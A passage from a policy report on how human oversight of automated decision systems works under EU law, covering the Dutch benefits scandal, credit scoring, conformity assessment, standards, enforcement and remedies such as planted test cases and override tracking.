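Reviewers could disagree with the model, but Amnesty International found in 2021 that they received no information about why it had flagged someone. They also worked under very strict rules. If parents could not prove they had paid their own share of the costs, the administration could demand back a whole year's benefit, and some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

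Careful reviewers would not have prevented the discrimination. Suppose one family in five in each group has made a small mistake in its paperwork, and the model sends 500 of 1,000 non-Dutch families for review but only 100 of 1,000 Dutch ones. The reviewers find 100 non-Dutch families with a mistake and 20 Dutch ones. Each finding is correct, so the reviewers have nothing to override, yet non-Dutch families are five times as likely to lose their benefits.

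Staff also discriminated without the model. When they suspected some Ghanaian applicants of fraud, they retrieved the records of all applicants with that nationality. One employee, the legal adviser Sandra Palmen, wrote in a 2017 memo that the administration had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The country's highest administrative court also accepted the strict repayment rule until October 2019.

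A parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for processing nationality data in an unlawful and discriminatory way. The state promised each recognised victim at least €30,000, but compensating tens of thousands of parents has taken years.

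### German lenders

Human judgement has a more clearly defined place in German credit lending. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), published by the Berlin research institute HIIG, draws on interviews with people in the industry. A bank typically combines a credit agency's score with its own data in a "traffic light" model. It approves green applications, rejects red ones and sends yellow ones to a risk analyst, who examines the applicant's finances and decides.

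Front-desk staff advise customers and help them avoid mistakes in their applications. They cannot change a clear result themselves, but they can sometimes ask for an exception. René Stephan, a customer adviser, described parents on parental leave whom he would never have expected the bank to offer a mortgage. A caseworker understood that their income had dropped only temporarily and told him to process the application manually.

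This arrangement lets analysts spend their time on cases the model cannot settle. Yellow cases come with no recommendation to follow blindly, so an override rate would mean little. But analysts may never see errors in cases the model classifies with high confidence. If the parents' reduced income produces a red light, their mortgage depends on meeting an adviser who knows whom to call. After *SCHUFA*, a rejection without such a call may also count as a solely automated decision.

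HIIG considers human expertise indispensable, but it published no figures on overrides or errors, so its interviews cannot show that analysts make fairer or more accurate decisions than the model would. It also found that employees' prejudices could affect decisions, and that some employees did not know whether their bank used AI or fixed rules. Most lenders still use fixed rules. The EU's revised consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, requires member states to give borrowers a right to human intervention when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically.

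### Staff who noticed the wrong scores

The clearest evidence of staff correcting a system well comes from outside the EU. Since 2016, hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later compared these with the scores it should have displayed. This gave them an independent way to tell which outputs were wrong, which the Polish job centres lacked.

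"A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop" (2020) found that workers screening calls to a child maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even if departing from it required a supervisor's approval. The workers did not know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit.

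A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute attributes the better results to the workers' freedom to consider additional information and override the score. It adds that this is easier for staff who are trained and experienced in making such decisions without an automated system. The Allegheny workers had made decisions that way before 2016, but someone who joins the hotline today learns the job with a score on the screen.

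## Who checks that providers and deployers do their part?

Outsiders, including auditors, judges, journalists and campaigners, exposed many of the faults in the systems used by Polish job centres, Spanish prisons and the Dutch tax administration. The AI Act relies more on providers and deployers to check themselves, at least until something goes wrong. The supermarket could buy the hiring tool and use it on all 400 applicants before anyone outside the two companies had examined it.

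| Step | Who carries it out | Is it a self-check? |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment before sale | The software company | Yes |
| Registration in an EU database | The software company | Yes |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Nobody, because the supermarket is a private employer | Yes, where a deployer has to make one |
| Monitoring in use | The software company and the supermarket | Yes |
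| Report of a serious incident | The software company | Yes, until the report reaches an authority |
| Investigation, orders and fines | National authorities | No |

### Before the first applicant

A conformity assessment is how a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, hiring tools and most other listed systems go through "internal control", which involves no outside body. In this procedure, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI*, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the requirements, and checks that its design process and plans for monitoring the tool match that documentation.

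The company then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. Here the mark means that the company itself has declared the tool compliant, though a buyer might take it for proof of an independent test. A company that overlooked carers when designing the tool may well overlook them again when assessing it.

Biometric systems are the main exception among the listed uses. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or similar specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need a "notified body", an independent assessor approved by a member state. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to other areas, according to the German engineering association VDE. VDE adds that a provider must repeat the assessment after substantially changing its system, unless it planned and documented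 the change in advance.

The software company must also register the tool in an EU database that the public can search. An applicant could look up what the tool is for if she knew its name. Private employers, unlike public authorities, do not have to register that they use a high-risk system, so she could not learn from the database that the supermarket had bought it.

Some deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a system. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires this of public bodies, of private companies that provide public services, and of anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. *Recital 96* lists education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. A city that used the hiring tool to find a manager for its swimming pool would have to do this assessment, but the supermarket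 would not.

The city would have to describe whom the tool might harm and how, who would oversee it, and what the city would do if something went wrong. It would send the results to the authority but would not have to wait for approval. The supermarket would probably still have to carry out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. The law firm Freshfields explains that this assessment focuses on risks to personal data, while Article 27 covers a wider range of rights, such as access to justice.

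In *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making*, Popescu Ljungholm (2026) wants to extend Article 27 to all commercial deployers of high-risk systems. She argues that the Act's heaviest duties fall on providers, although deployers affect people most directly. An assessment might make the chain consider carers before buying the tool, but it would also be another document in which an organisation judges its own plans. The Danish Institute for Human Rights and another non-profit organisation recommend involving the people affected, in a guide described in ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Amsterdam involved its Participation Council, then went ahead against the council's advice.

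### When something goes wrong

A "serious incident" under the Act can be a death, an injury or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify. The software company must normally report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. In late 2025 the Commission was preparing guidance on such reports, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

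This duty works better for industrial robots than for software that ranks people. When a robot crushes someone's hand, the harm is obvious. At the supermarket, somebody must first notice that carers rank low and tell the software company, which must then conclude that its own product probably broke discrimination law.

The reports go to a market surveillance authority, a type of body from product safety law, where it takes unsafe products off the market. The authority can demand the company's documents and data, order the company to correct the tool and, if necessary, have the tool withdrawn. Anyone who believes that an organisation has broken the Act can complain to the authority, but the Act only requires it to take complaints into account in its work. Under the GDPR, by contrast, the data protection authority must tell the applicant what became of her complaint, and she can go to court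 if it does nothing.

She may also have to find out which authority is responsible. Under the EU's 2026 amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises a system if its provider, or a company in the same group, developed the general-purpose model inside it. If the software company bought its language model from an unrelated company, a national authority supervises the tool. A national authority supervises the supermarket in either case.

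The maximum fines depend on the breach.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most duties of providers and deployers | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies, and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. If the supermarket chain has a turnover of €20 billion, it could be fined up to €600 million for neglecting its duties as a deployer. If the software company has 60 employees and a turnover of €10 million, its maximum fine for a biased tool would be €300,000, even if hundreds of employers used the tool. Each member state decides whether and how much its public bodies can be fined, so a welfare office may face no fine.

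### Standards that are not finished

The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and "appropriate" measures against bias. Harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request, are meant to turn such words into instructions an engineer can follow. The Commission told the EU Ombudsman that it reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. The standards are voluntary, but the law presumes that a system that follows one meets the matching requirement. This presumption is especially valuable to companies that assess their own compliance.

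In May 2023, the European Commission asked two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. That October they adopted an exceptional measure, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a draft passed the public enquiry, in which national members vote and comment, they could skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version.

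The draft standard on quality management failed its enquiry. According to ETUC's February newsletter, too few national members supported it, those that did represented too little of the population, and it drew 1,288 comments. CEN-CENELEC revised the draft and adopted it in July 2026. In *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), CEN-CENELEC wrote, "This standard changes everything". The standard took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

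The standard changes less for the applicant at number 212. It covers how a provider organises its work, such as who is responsible for testing and what records the company keeps. A company could follow all its procedures and still sell a tool that ranks carers low. Smaller providers also may not need the full system, because the 2026 amendment allows all small and medium-sized companies to use a simplified one.

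The standard on human oversight is still a draft. In February 2026 it was part of a longer document that also covered logging and transparency, but by July Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government overview, listed it separately. The German enquiry ran from 7 August to 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute. A copy of the draft costs at least €105.20. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as intended primarily for organisations that put systems on the market or into service. It may therefore contain little about how many recruiters the supermarket needs or how long they should spend on a CV.

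The bias standard is also a draft, with a German edition dated November 2026. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes its subject as bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and deployer according to their specification of the system. This could leave a large gap. If the software company specifies that the tool should favour people with unbroken careers, the resulting disadvantage for carers is arguably wanted, and the standard might not cover it, though discrimination law would still apply.

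Internet Policy Review's *Standardised bias?* questions how far standards bodies can deal with bias. Deciding how much difference between groups is acceptable is partly a political choice, and engineers and company representatives have no special authority to make it. The Ombudsman investigated a related complaint about the transparency and balance of the standard-setting process. According to the case record published with a reply from the European Commission (2026), the inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration.

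### The case for and against the delay

The high-risk duties for listed uses were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to link their start to the availability of standards and other support, with December 2027 as the latest date. Lawmakers kept that date but dropped the link, so the duties will begin then whether or not the standards are ready.

According to the amendment's preamble, the main reasons for the delay were that the standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were all late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Providers had complained about this for some time. *Making digital regulation work* reports on interviews with 23 of them, including the French model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. It concludes that most organisations, especially smaller ones, would have too little time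 between the final standards and the start of the duties. The German AI Association and an institute linked to the investor General Catalyst carried out the study, so it reflects the industry's interests. But a company that must build testing into its product does need to know what to test for. Banks also welcomed the delay, according to Clancy (2026) in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*.

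Consumer groups objected that the delay would harm ordinary people. In *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, Armangau quotes Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, who warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. BEUC's director, Agustín Reyna, called the proposal deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". Discrimination law and the GDPR still offer some protection in the meantime, but for another 16 months people will lack the logs, documents and notices that would help them use those laws. The delay also widens the exception for existing systems, which will now cover a tool that reaches the market in March 2027.

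The lack of technical standards is a strong reason to delay the software company's duties but a weaker reason to delay the supermarket's. The supermarket needs no technical standard to tell applicants that it uses a ranking tool, or to give its recruiter the authority to depart from the ranking. Lawmakers could have started these duties on time, although the recruiter would then have had to oversee the tool before its provider was required to give her employer proper instructions.

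A second delay is possible, but CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the Commission is drafting interim guidance in case the standards are still missing in 2027. This guidance would help providers interpret the law but would not give them a presumption of compliance.

### Enforcement so far

Most enforcement so far has been under the GDPR. Uber's fine of almost €825 million is exceptional. In 2023 the Berlin data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for refusing to tell a customer with a high income and a good credit record specifically why its software had rejected his credit card application. The Italian authority fined Foodinho, Glovo's local subsidiary, €2.6 million in 2021, partly over the algorithms that managed its delivery riders. In 2024 it fined Foodinho another €5 million, again partly over automated decisions about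 riders, so the first fine had evidently not solved the problem.

Fines are harder to collect from a company that has no office in the EU. In 2024, the Dutch authority imposed a €30.5 million fine on Clearview AI, an American company that had scraped billions of facial images from the internet. The authority noted that earlier fines from other European authorities had not changed the company's behaviour.

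The AI Act has not yet produced a case on the scale of Uber's. Its first prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and its penalty rules since August 2025, but a fine also requires an authority with the power to impose it. Hanane Taidi, who heads an association of testing and certification companies, told Euronews in November 2025 that many member states had missed the August deadline to name their authorities. She has an interest in the matter, because her members cannot become notified bodies until the national structures exist, but the preamble to the amendment confirms the delay.

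Popescu Ljungholm argues that enforcement authorities lack the technical training and resources to check how complex systems work. Her argument is based on legal analysis, not a survey of their staff, but the hiring tool shows why skills matter. The company's documentation gives an accuracy of 95 percent. To discover that the errors fall on carers, an official must know to ask for results broken down by career gap, or run the test.

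### A prison project that stopped early

A law can change behaviour before anyone enforces it. In 2023 the Catalan justice department set aside €200,000 for software to monitor inmates at Mas d'Enric prison, near Tarragona. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish Inmates Not to Be Automatically Monitored in Fear of AI Act*, the contract called for a system that would profile how likely inmates were to be aggressive and use cameras to analyse their faces and gestures for signs of smuggling. When AlgorithmWatch asked for the scientific literature behind this, the department replied that it did not have the information.

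In January 2024 the Catalan justice minister, Gemma Ubasart, announced that it was "more prudent not to continue with this project" and referred to the debate about the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament had not yet adopted. The campaigners AlgorithmWatch contacted considered her decision the Act's first effect.

They may be right, but the Act was not the only pressure on the department. A university research centre and 40 non-profit organisations had publicly condemned the project, and the department had not finished its data protection assessment. By the department's account, the project was also in a very preliminary phase, which made it easy to abandon. The same department kept RisCanvi, which prisons already relied on. This suggests that the Act may be better at deterring new projects than at removing systems already in use.

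The Act would not clearly have banned the cameras, since its ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools, not prisons. The department may have acted more cautiously than the law required. Other organisations could be equally cautious and give up useful systems, and the loss would go unnoticed.

### Who takes the blame?

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

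One of her examples was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but because of automation they also had little practice in flying manually at high altitude, and they had to take over at the most confusing moment.

The same pattern appeared in Arizona in 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The safety driver had been watching a video on her phone. Investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber's safety culture, and found that the software had not been designed to expect pedestrians outside crossings. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

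The recruiter could end up in a similar position. If the chain gives her two hours for 400 applications and a newspaper then reports that it rejects carers, the chain can point out that a trained employee was responsible for oversight. The AI Act aims its fines at organisations, which should limit this, but it does not stop her employer from disciplining her.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticise the practice of mentioning a "human in the loop" to make a system look safe, before anything has gone wrong, without showing what the person contributes. They call this humanwashing, by analogy with "greenwashing". They also consider the loop a poor metaphor. A robot's operator receives information from the machine and sends instructions back, but a system that ranks people has no such return path. They advise readers to ask what effect the person has and what evidence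 there is for it.

That is a good test, and the Polish job centres would have struggled to pass it. However, the paper does not measure how often organisations humanwash, and it overstates one legal point by suggesting that people lose all GDPR protection once a human is involved. They keep their general GDPR rights, and token human review does not exempt a decision from Article 22.

### What liability law still covers

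Wilson and colleagues also found an incentive for humanwashing in the proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission put forward in 2022 to make it easier for victims to sue over harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the harmful output. But it excluded cases in which the AI only gave advice and a person then made the decision. The directive might have helped the 380 applicants whose CVs the recruiter never opened, but probably not the 15 whose CVs she read and turned down.

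The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Victims who want to prove fault must therefore rely on national law, which differs between member states.

The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. If an AI fails to flag a tumour and the radiologist misses it too, the patient can claim compensation from the software's manufacturer without proving negligence, though she must show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her. If the manufacturer defies a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The radiologist's mistake also does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. For physical injuries, then, the directive partly prevents companies from shifting the blame for an AI's failure onto a member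 of staff.

The directive does not help the applicant at number 212, because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination by itself. She would have to sue the supermarket under discrimination law, or claim compensation under the GDPR if the supermarket had processed her data unlawfully.

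## What could make human oversight work better?

The supermarket could help its recruiter notice that something is wrong with number 212 by warning her about the tool, changing what she sees on the screen, giving her more time, or testing whether she catches errors. These remedies address different causes of failure, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

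In its 2025 report on human oversight, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) lists twelve assumptions that organisations and lawmakers wrongly make. Five of them appear below, with the EDPS's examples.

| Mistaken assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The system will only meet the conditions it was designed for | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the driver died |
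| Explanations help overseers | In an experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong advice on antidepressants, accompanied by simple explanations, led to worse choices of treatment |
| Overseers have the authority to decide | In 2020 a British exam regulator's algorithm gave about 40 percent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and its advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used it |
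| Oversight can make up for a poor system | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe cancer treatments, and many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge it |
| Overseers want to prevent harm | Staff at Australia's welfare agency sent out automated debt notices without proper review, because their targets rewarded volume |

The other seven include the beliefs that a system will hand unusual cases to a person, that a supervised decision is not automated, and that overseers know what they are supposed to do.

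Better training alone is not enough, because it would not have given the exam regulator's advisers any power or changed the Australian staff's targets. The EDPS therefore starts from four conditions for effective oversight: an overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to override it, and the intention to protect the people affected. Its advice, which is not binding, mostly covers understandable models and clear interfaces for providers, and time, training and working conditions for deployers.

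### Warnings and training

A warning is the simplest remedy for automation bias. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of warning in a task much like the recruiter's. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to imagine working in human resources and choose applicants for two management jobs. For each job, participants had up to ten minutes to pick five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated them.

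The researchers had built three errors into each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise an Austrian academic title. Participants could find these errors only by clicking through to the applicants' details.

One group received only basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems sometimes make errors and that checking the ratings was essential. A third read that the GDPR required them to check, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

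| Average per person | Basic instructions | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job | 4.10 of 5 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second job | 4.46 of 5 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Rating of their own decisions | 3.72 of 5 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

People who had read the warning about errors checked more, at least on some measures, and rated their own decisions more highly, but they did not choose significantly better applicants. The higher ratings are partly justified, since two of the four questions behind them asked how thoroughly people had checked. The notice about responsibility had no significant effect on checking or on choices, which is a reason for employers not to rely on a line about responsibility in the recruiter's contract.

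Warnings might still be useful despite the experiment's results. Participants who looked at more of the details generally chose better. Even those with basic instructions got more than four out of five right, which left little room for improvement, and with about 30 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit.

Showing overseers how a system fails may work better than giving them a written warning. Kupfer and colleagues cite experiments on industrial process control in which people who had seen the system go wrong during training relied on it less afterwards. The EDPS likewise recommends training overseers on real examples of wrong outputs. It also recommends telling them which kind of error does more harm, for example whether missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm.

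This kind of training takes a few hours per person, but someone has to find examples of the tool's errors first. If the software company does not know that its tool scores carers too low, it will train the recruiter on other errors. She may then become good at spotting diplomas the tool failed to recognise, but still accept the low score at number 212.

### What the screen shows

The EDPS wants systems to show a confidence level for each output. A recruiter with limited time could then start with the cases where confidence is low. But the clinicians in the Chinese study of knee scans had this information, and wrong suggestions still misled them when the AI's confidence was low. A confidence score also helps little when a system gives a wrong output with high confidence. For example, a tool trained on records in which the chain almost never hired carers may rate a carer as unsuitable with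 high confidence.

More detail does not clearly improve oversight either. In the personnel selection experiment, half of the participants saw a single percentage for each applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those who saw the single figure spent less time on the overview page but chose equally well. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists explanations among the measures with limited effect on oversight, because an explanation does not guarantee that people understand the system or intervene at the right moment.

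Another option is to ask the overseer for her own judgement before showing her the AI's. This targets automation bias, since she cannot rely on a score she hasn't seen. It also produces useful evidence, because the log will record when she marks an applicant as suitable and then changes her mind as soon as the score appears. The EDPS recommends this for non-urgent tasks and suggests that auditors check whether it would improve a given system.

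It takes a lot of time, because the recruiter has to assess every CV as if there were no tool. At three minutes each, 400 CVs take 20 hours, and the supermarket presumably bought the tool to avoid that work. She could assess a random sample of 40 this way in two hours. That would show how much the scores influence her, but it would protect only those 40 applicants.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice could also replace one bias with another, because people who have committed to an opinion may defend it against good advice. The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment already gave the AI too little weight, and deciding first might have made this worse.

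### Oversight as a job

Overseers also have to stay attentive for hours, which depends partly on whether the work is bearable. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists in total, all of whom had marked students' work before. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer.

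Most participants began by re-marking every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found this inefficient, and several felt bored, frustrated or useless. One participant concentrated on answers with full marks, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students the AI might have failed unfairly, and had a better time.

The researchers identified four needs from the participants' comments: understanding their role, understanding the AI, contributing something meaningful, and having contact with others. The participants then designed their own screens on paper. They sorted the answers so that borderline cases stood out, and added reminders to take breaks and a place to share odd answers with colleagues. Some left out the "accept" button because having to approve each grade had tempted them to mark everything again. One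 group wanted a chatbot with a human name, though Faas and colleagues caution that a human-like AI could increase bias.

The workshops did not test whether these designs help anyone find more errors, and 12 people marking exams cannot represent every overseer. Leaving out the "accept" button can also conflict with the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions. It encourages the overseer to spend her time where it matters most, but it means she never looks at many of the cases. In hiring, the rejections she doesn't look at could be solely automated.

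Time and authority are harder for a designer to supply. The EDPS advises deployers to give overseers enough time, stable contracts and fair pay, and to make sure nobody fears consequences for overriding the system. When something goes wrong, the organisation should examine why its procedures allowed it as well as why the person failed to stop it.

The evidence for these measures comes mainly from workplaces that lacked them, such as the Polish job centres. The Allegheny hotline workers, who had more freedom, did notice wrong scores. Neither case was a controlled test of time or authority alone, so nobody knows how many more errors the recruiter would catch with 20 hours instead of two.

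A second overseer costs as much as the first and may add less than expected. The EDPS distinguishes two arrangements. In one, a colleague reviews the first person's decision. In the other, both decide without knowing each other's answer, so the second cannot simply follow the first. But Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight simulation in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring example with two overseers and found a risk that neither would feel responsible.

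### Planting errors on purpose

If a system is usually right, an overseer may go weeks without seeing an obvious mistake and gradually stop looking. Airport-style X-ray screening counters this with Threat Image Projection, in which the machine occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon or another threat into the image of a harmless bag. The screener immediately learns whether she caught it. The EDPS recommends the technique to keep overseers alert. It also measures how many errors overseers notice, information that most deployers lack.

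The supermarket could add 20 fictitious applicants to the 400, well qualified but with scores that are far too low. Reading the extra CVs would take the recruiter an hour. If she identifies 12 of the 20 as wrongly scored, she has caught 60 percent of the planted errors. With only 20 cases, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent. With 100 cases, spread over several vacancies, the range would narrow to about 50 to 70 percent.

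Planted errors alone are not enough, because a recruiter who overrode every score would catch all of them and ruin the ranking. The supermarket would also have to plant applicants with correct scores and count how often she changed those. It could also send the same CV under a man's name for one vacancy and a woman's name for another, to see whether she is more willing to believe a score is wrong for one sex than for the other.

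To use this method, someone has to decide what the correct score would be, which is easy for a picture of a gun and much harder for a future store manager. The planted errors may be more obvious than the real ones, and if the chain does not know that the tool scores carers wrongly, it may never plant that kind of error. The chain must also remove the fictitious applicants before they take interview slots from real people.

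Despite these problems, planted cases come closer to proving that oversight works than any document does. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, expect compliance tests to range from simple checklists to studies that measure whether overseers detect errors and correct them properly. The studies provide real evidence but require people who know how to run experiments. Studies like these seem to be rare even at leading AI developers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that outside researchers have planted flaws to test automated monitors, but that nobody has publicly shared a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them.

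### Checking overrides and outcomes

Green (2021), in an article on government algorithms, discusses evidence that officials' overrides can introduce racial bias and suggests tracking overrides. Suppose the recruiter overrides the system's rejection of 12 applicants in a year, ten men and two women. She may have had a good reason each time, and the pattern becomes visible only when someone reviews the 12 cases together.

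To find such patterns, the chain needs to record who was overridden and why. The EDPS mentions asking overseers to explain each rejected output. The Polish job centres did that, and it made agreeing with the computer the easier choice. It would be fairer to ask the recruiter for reasons in a random sample of all cases, including those where she followed the score. She would write more explanations, but disagreeing with the score would no longer mean extra work.

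The chain should also monitor final results by group, because they reflect the effects of both the tool and the recruiter. Gaube and colleagues assign this to a separate layer of oversight. In their framework, one person corrects individual outputs as they appear, others review totals over days or weeks and have the system changed if necessary, and compliance staff enforce the law. The same person may have more than one of these roles. The framework came out of a seminar of researchers from several disciplines, who applied it to four examples but have not tested whether it reduces harm.

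The people watching the totals could learn very little from a single vacancy. If 20 of the 400 applicants have long career gaps and the recruiter reads only the top 20 CVs, a tool that treated carers like everyone else would place one carer in the top 20 on average, but none in about 35 percent of cases. If no carer reached the top 20 in ten vacancies in a row, the probability of that happening by chance would be less than one in 10,000. A large chain could therefore detect the problem within months, but a small firm that hires one manager a year might never detect it.

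A CV shows career gaps but usually not ethnic origin. Monitoring also comes too late for people already rejected, unless the chain contacts them again.

The EDPS has similar reservations about reviewing samples of decisions after they take effect. These reviews don't help applicants outside the sample, and errors that affect a small group are easy to miss. The EDPS recommends sampling across groups and checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also wants organisations to collect complaints and comments from the people affected, who may notice problems that nobody thought to measure.

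### The case for testing oversight before adoption

All these remedies assume that the organisation should use the system and needs better overseers. Green questions this. He surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight expected of them.

Green argues that policies requiring human oversight can be worse than useless. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, so the requirement makes the algorithm look acceptable without improving it. If the algorithm harms someone, the vendor and the agency can blame the official. This reasoning resembles Elish's account of the "moral crumple zone", but Green directs it at lawmakers because their rules create the official's role.

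He proposes moving the main responsibility from the individual to the institution, in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide empirical evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

Under this rule, the Polish ministry would have had to show in advance that counsellors could recognise a wrong profile despite their caseloads, and it would probably have failed. The AI Act's fundamental rights assessment requires only a description of the oversight, not evidence that it works.

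The EDPS supports part of Green's proposal. It wants public evaluation and approval to complement human oversight, and would ban some systems, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, rather than appoint someone to oversee them. It also describes legal scholar Johann Laux's scheme, in which organisations would publish the results of tests on their overseers and rotate the people who do the checking.

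Green's approach would be slow and costly, and a successful test does not guarantee success in practice, as Amsterdam found with its corrected model. A strict burden of proof for algorithms may also protect existing practices that nobody has tested, such as the judgement of biased caseworkers. Public approval does not guarantee fairness either, since voters may have little sympathy for people suspected of benefit fraud. Green wrote about governments, but a supermarket has no electorate, so a regulator or the employees' representatives would have to take the public's place.

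Even so, it is hard to reject his central demand that a deployer relying on human oversight to justify using a risky system have some evidence that the oversight works. Planting errors could be one way to get this evidence, and a trial with a few hundred cases would cost little compared with a system that affects thousands of people.

### What individual review is for

Green also discusses the argument that, accuracy aside, a person should be involved because justice requires someone to consider each case on its own merits. A tool can compare the applicant at number 212 only with people who resemble her in the data, but a recruiter can ask what she did during those five years and may learn that she organised a team of carers and managed their budget. On this view, she is entitled to that attention even if recruiters who give it make slightly worse choices on average.

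The right to contest a decision also depends on someone being able to hear the objection. In-Mind's essay criticises the AI Act for focusing almost exclusively on reducing risks, when oversight can also make decisions more transparent and easier to challenge. It advises organisations to decide what oversight is for before they design it. Checking for errors requires figures and test results, while hearing complaints requires time to listen and the power to reopen a case.

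This is a good reply to anyone who would abolish individual review because it doesn't improve accuracy, but a poor defence of the oversight that Green criticises. A recruiter who approves 380 rejections with one click has not considered anyone's merits, and applicants gain no dignity from an approval they never hear about. The In-Mind paper also notes that involving a person who cannot change a decision does not make it easier to contest.

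Green's proposal allows such review, since he objects to making individual oversight the main safeguard, not to hearing complaints. It need not take much time. If ten of the 380 rejected applicants asked for a proper reconsideration, and each reconsideration took half an hour, the recruiter would need five hours. Only applicants who knew they could ask would benefit, so the supermarket would have to mention the option in its rejection letters.

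## Do the rules still work for general-purpose models and AI agents?

The supermarket's hiring tool only ranks people who have already applied. An AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps with little human input, could do most of the recruiting. Suppose the software company sells one, built on another company's large language model, and the recruiter tells it to find a manager for a new store. It searches 6,000 profiles on a professional network, writes to 300 people, ranks the 90 who reply and books interviews with eight of them. This takes only a few minutes, apart from the wait for replies.

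| What the agent does | Where the recruiter could step in | What she would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces 6,000 profiles to 300 | Before the search starts | Whom the search criteria leave out |
| Writes 300 messages | Before they go out | Whether the agent describes the job differently to men and women |
| Ranks 90 people | Before anyone uses the ranking | Individual CVs, and figures for groups |
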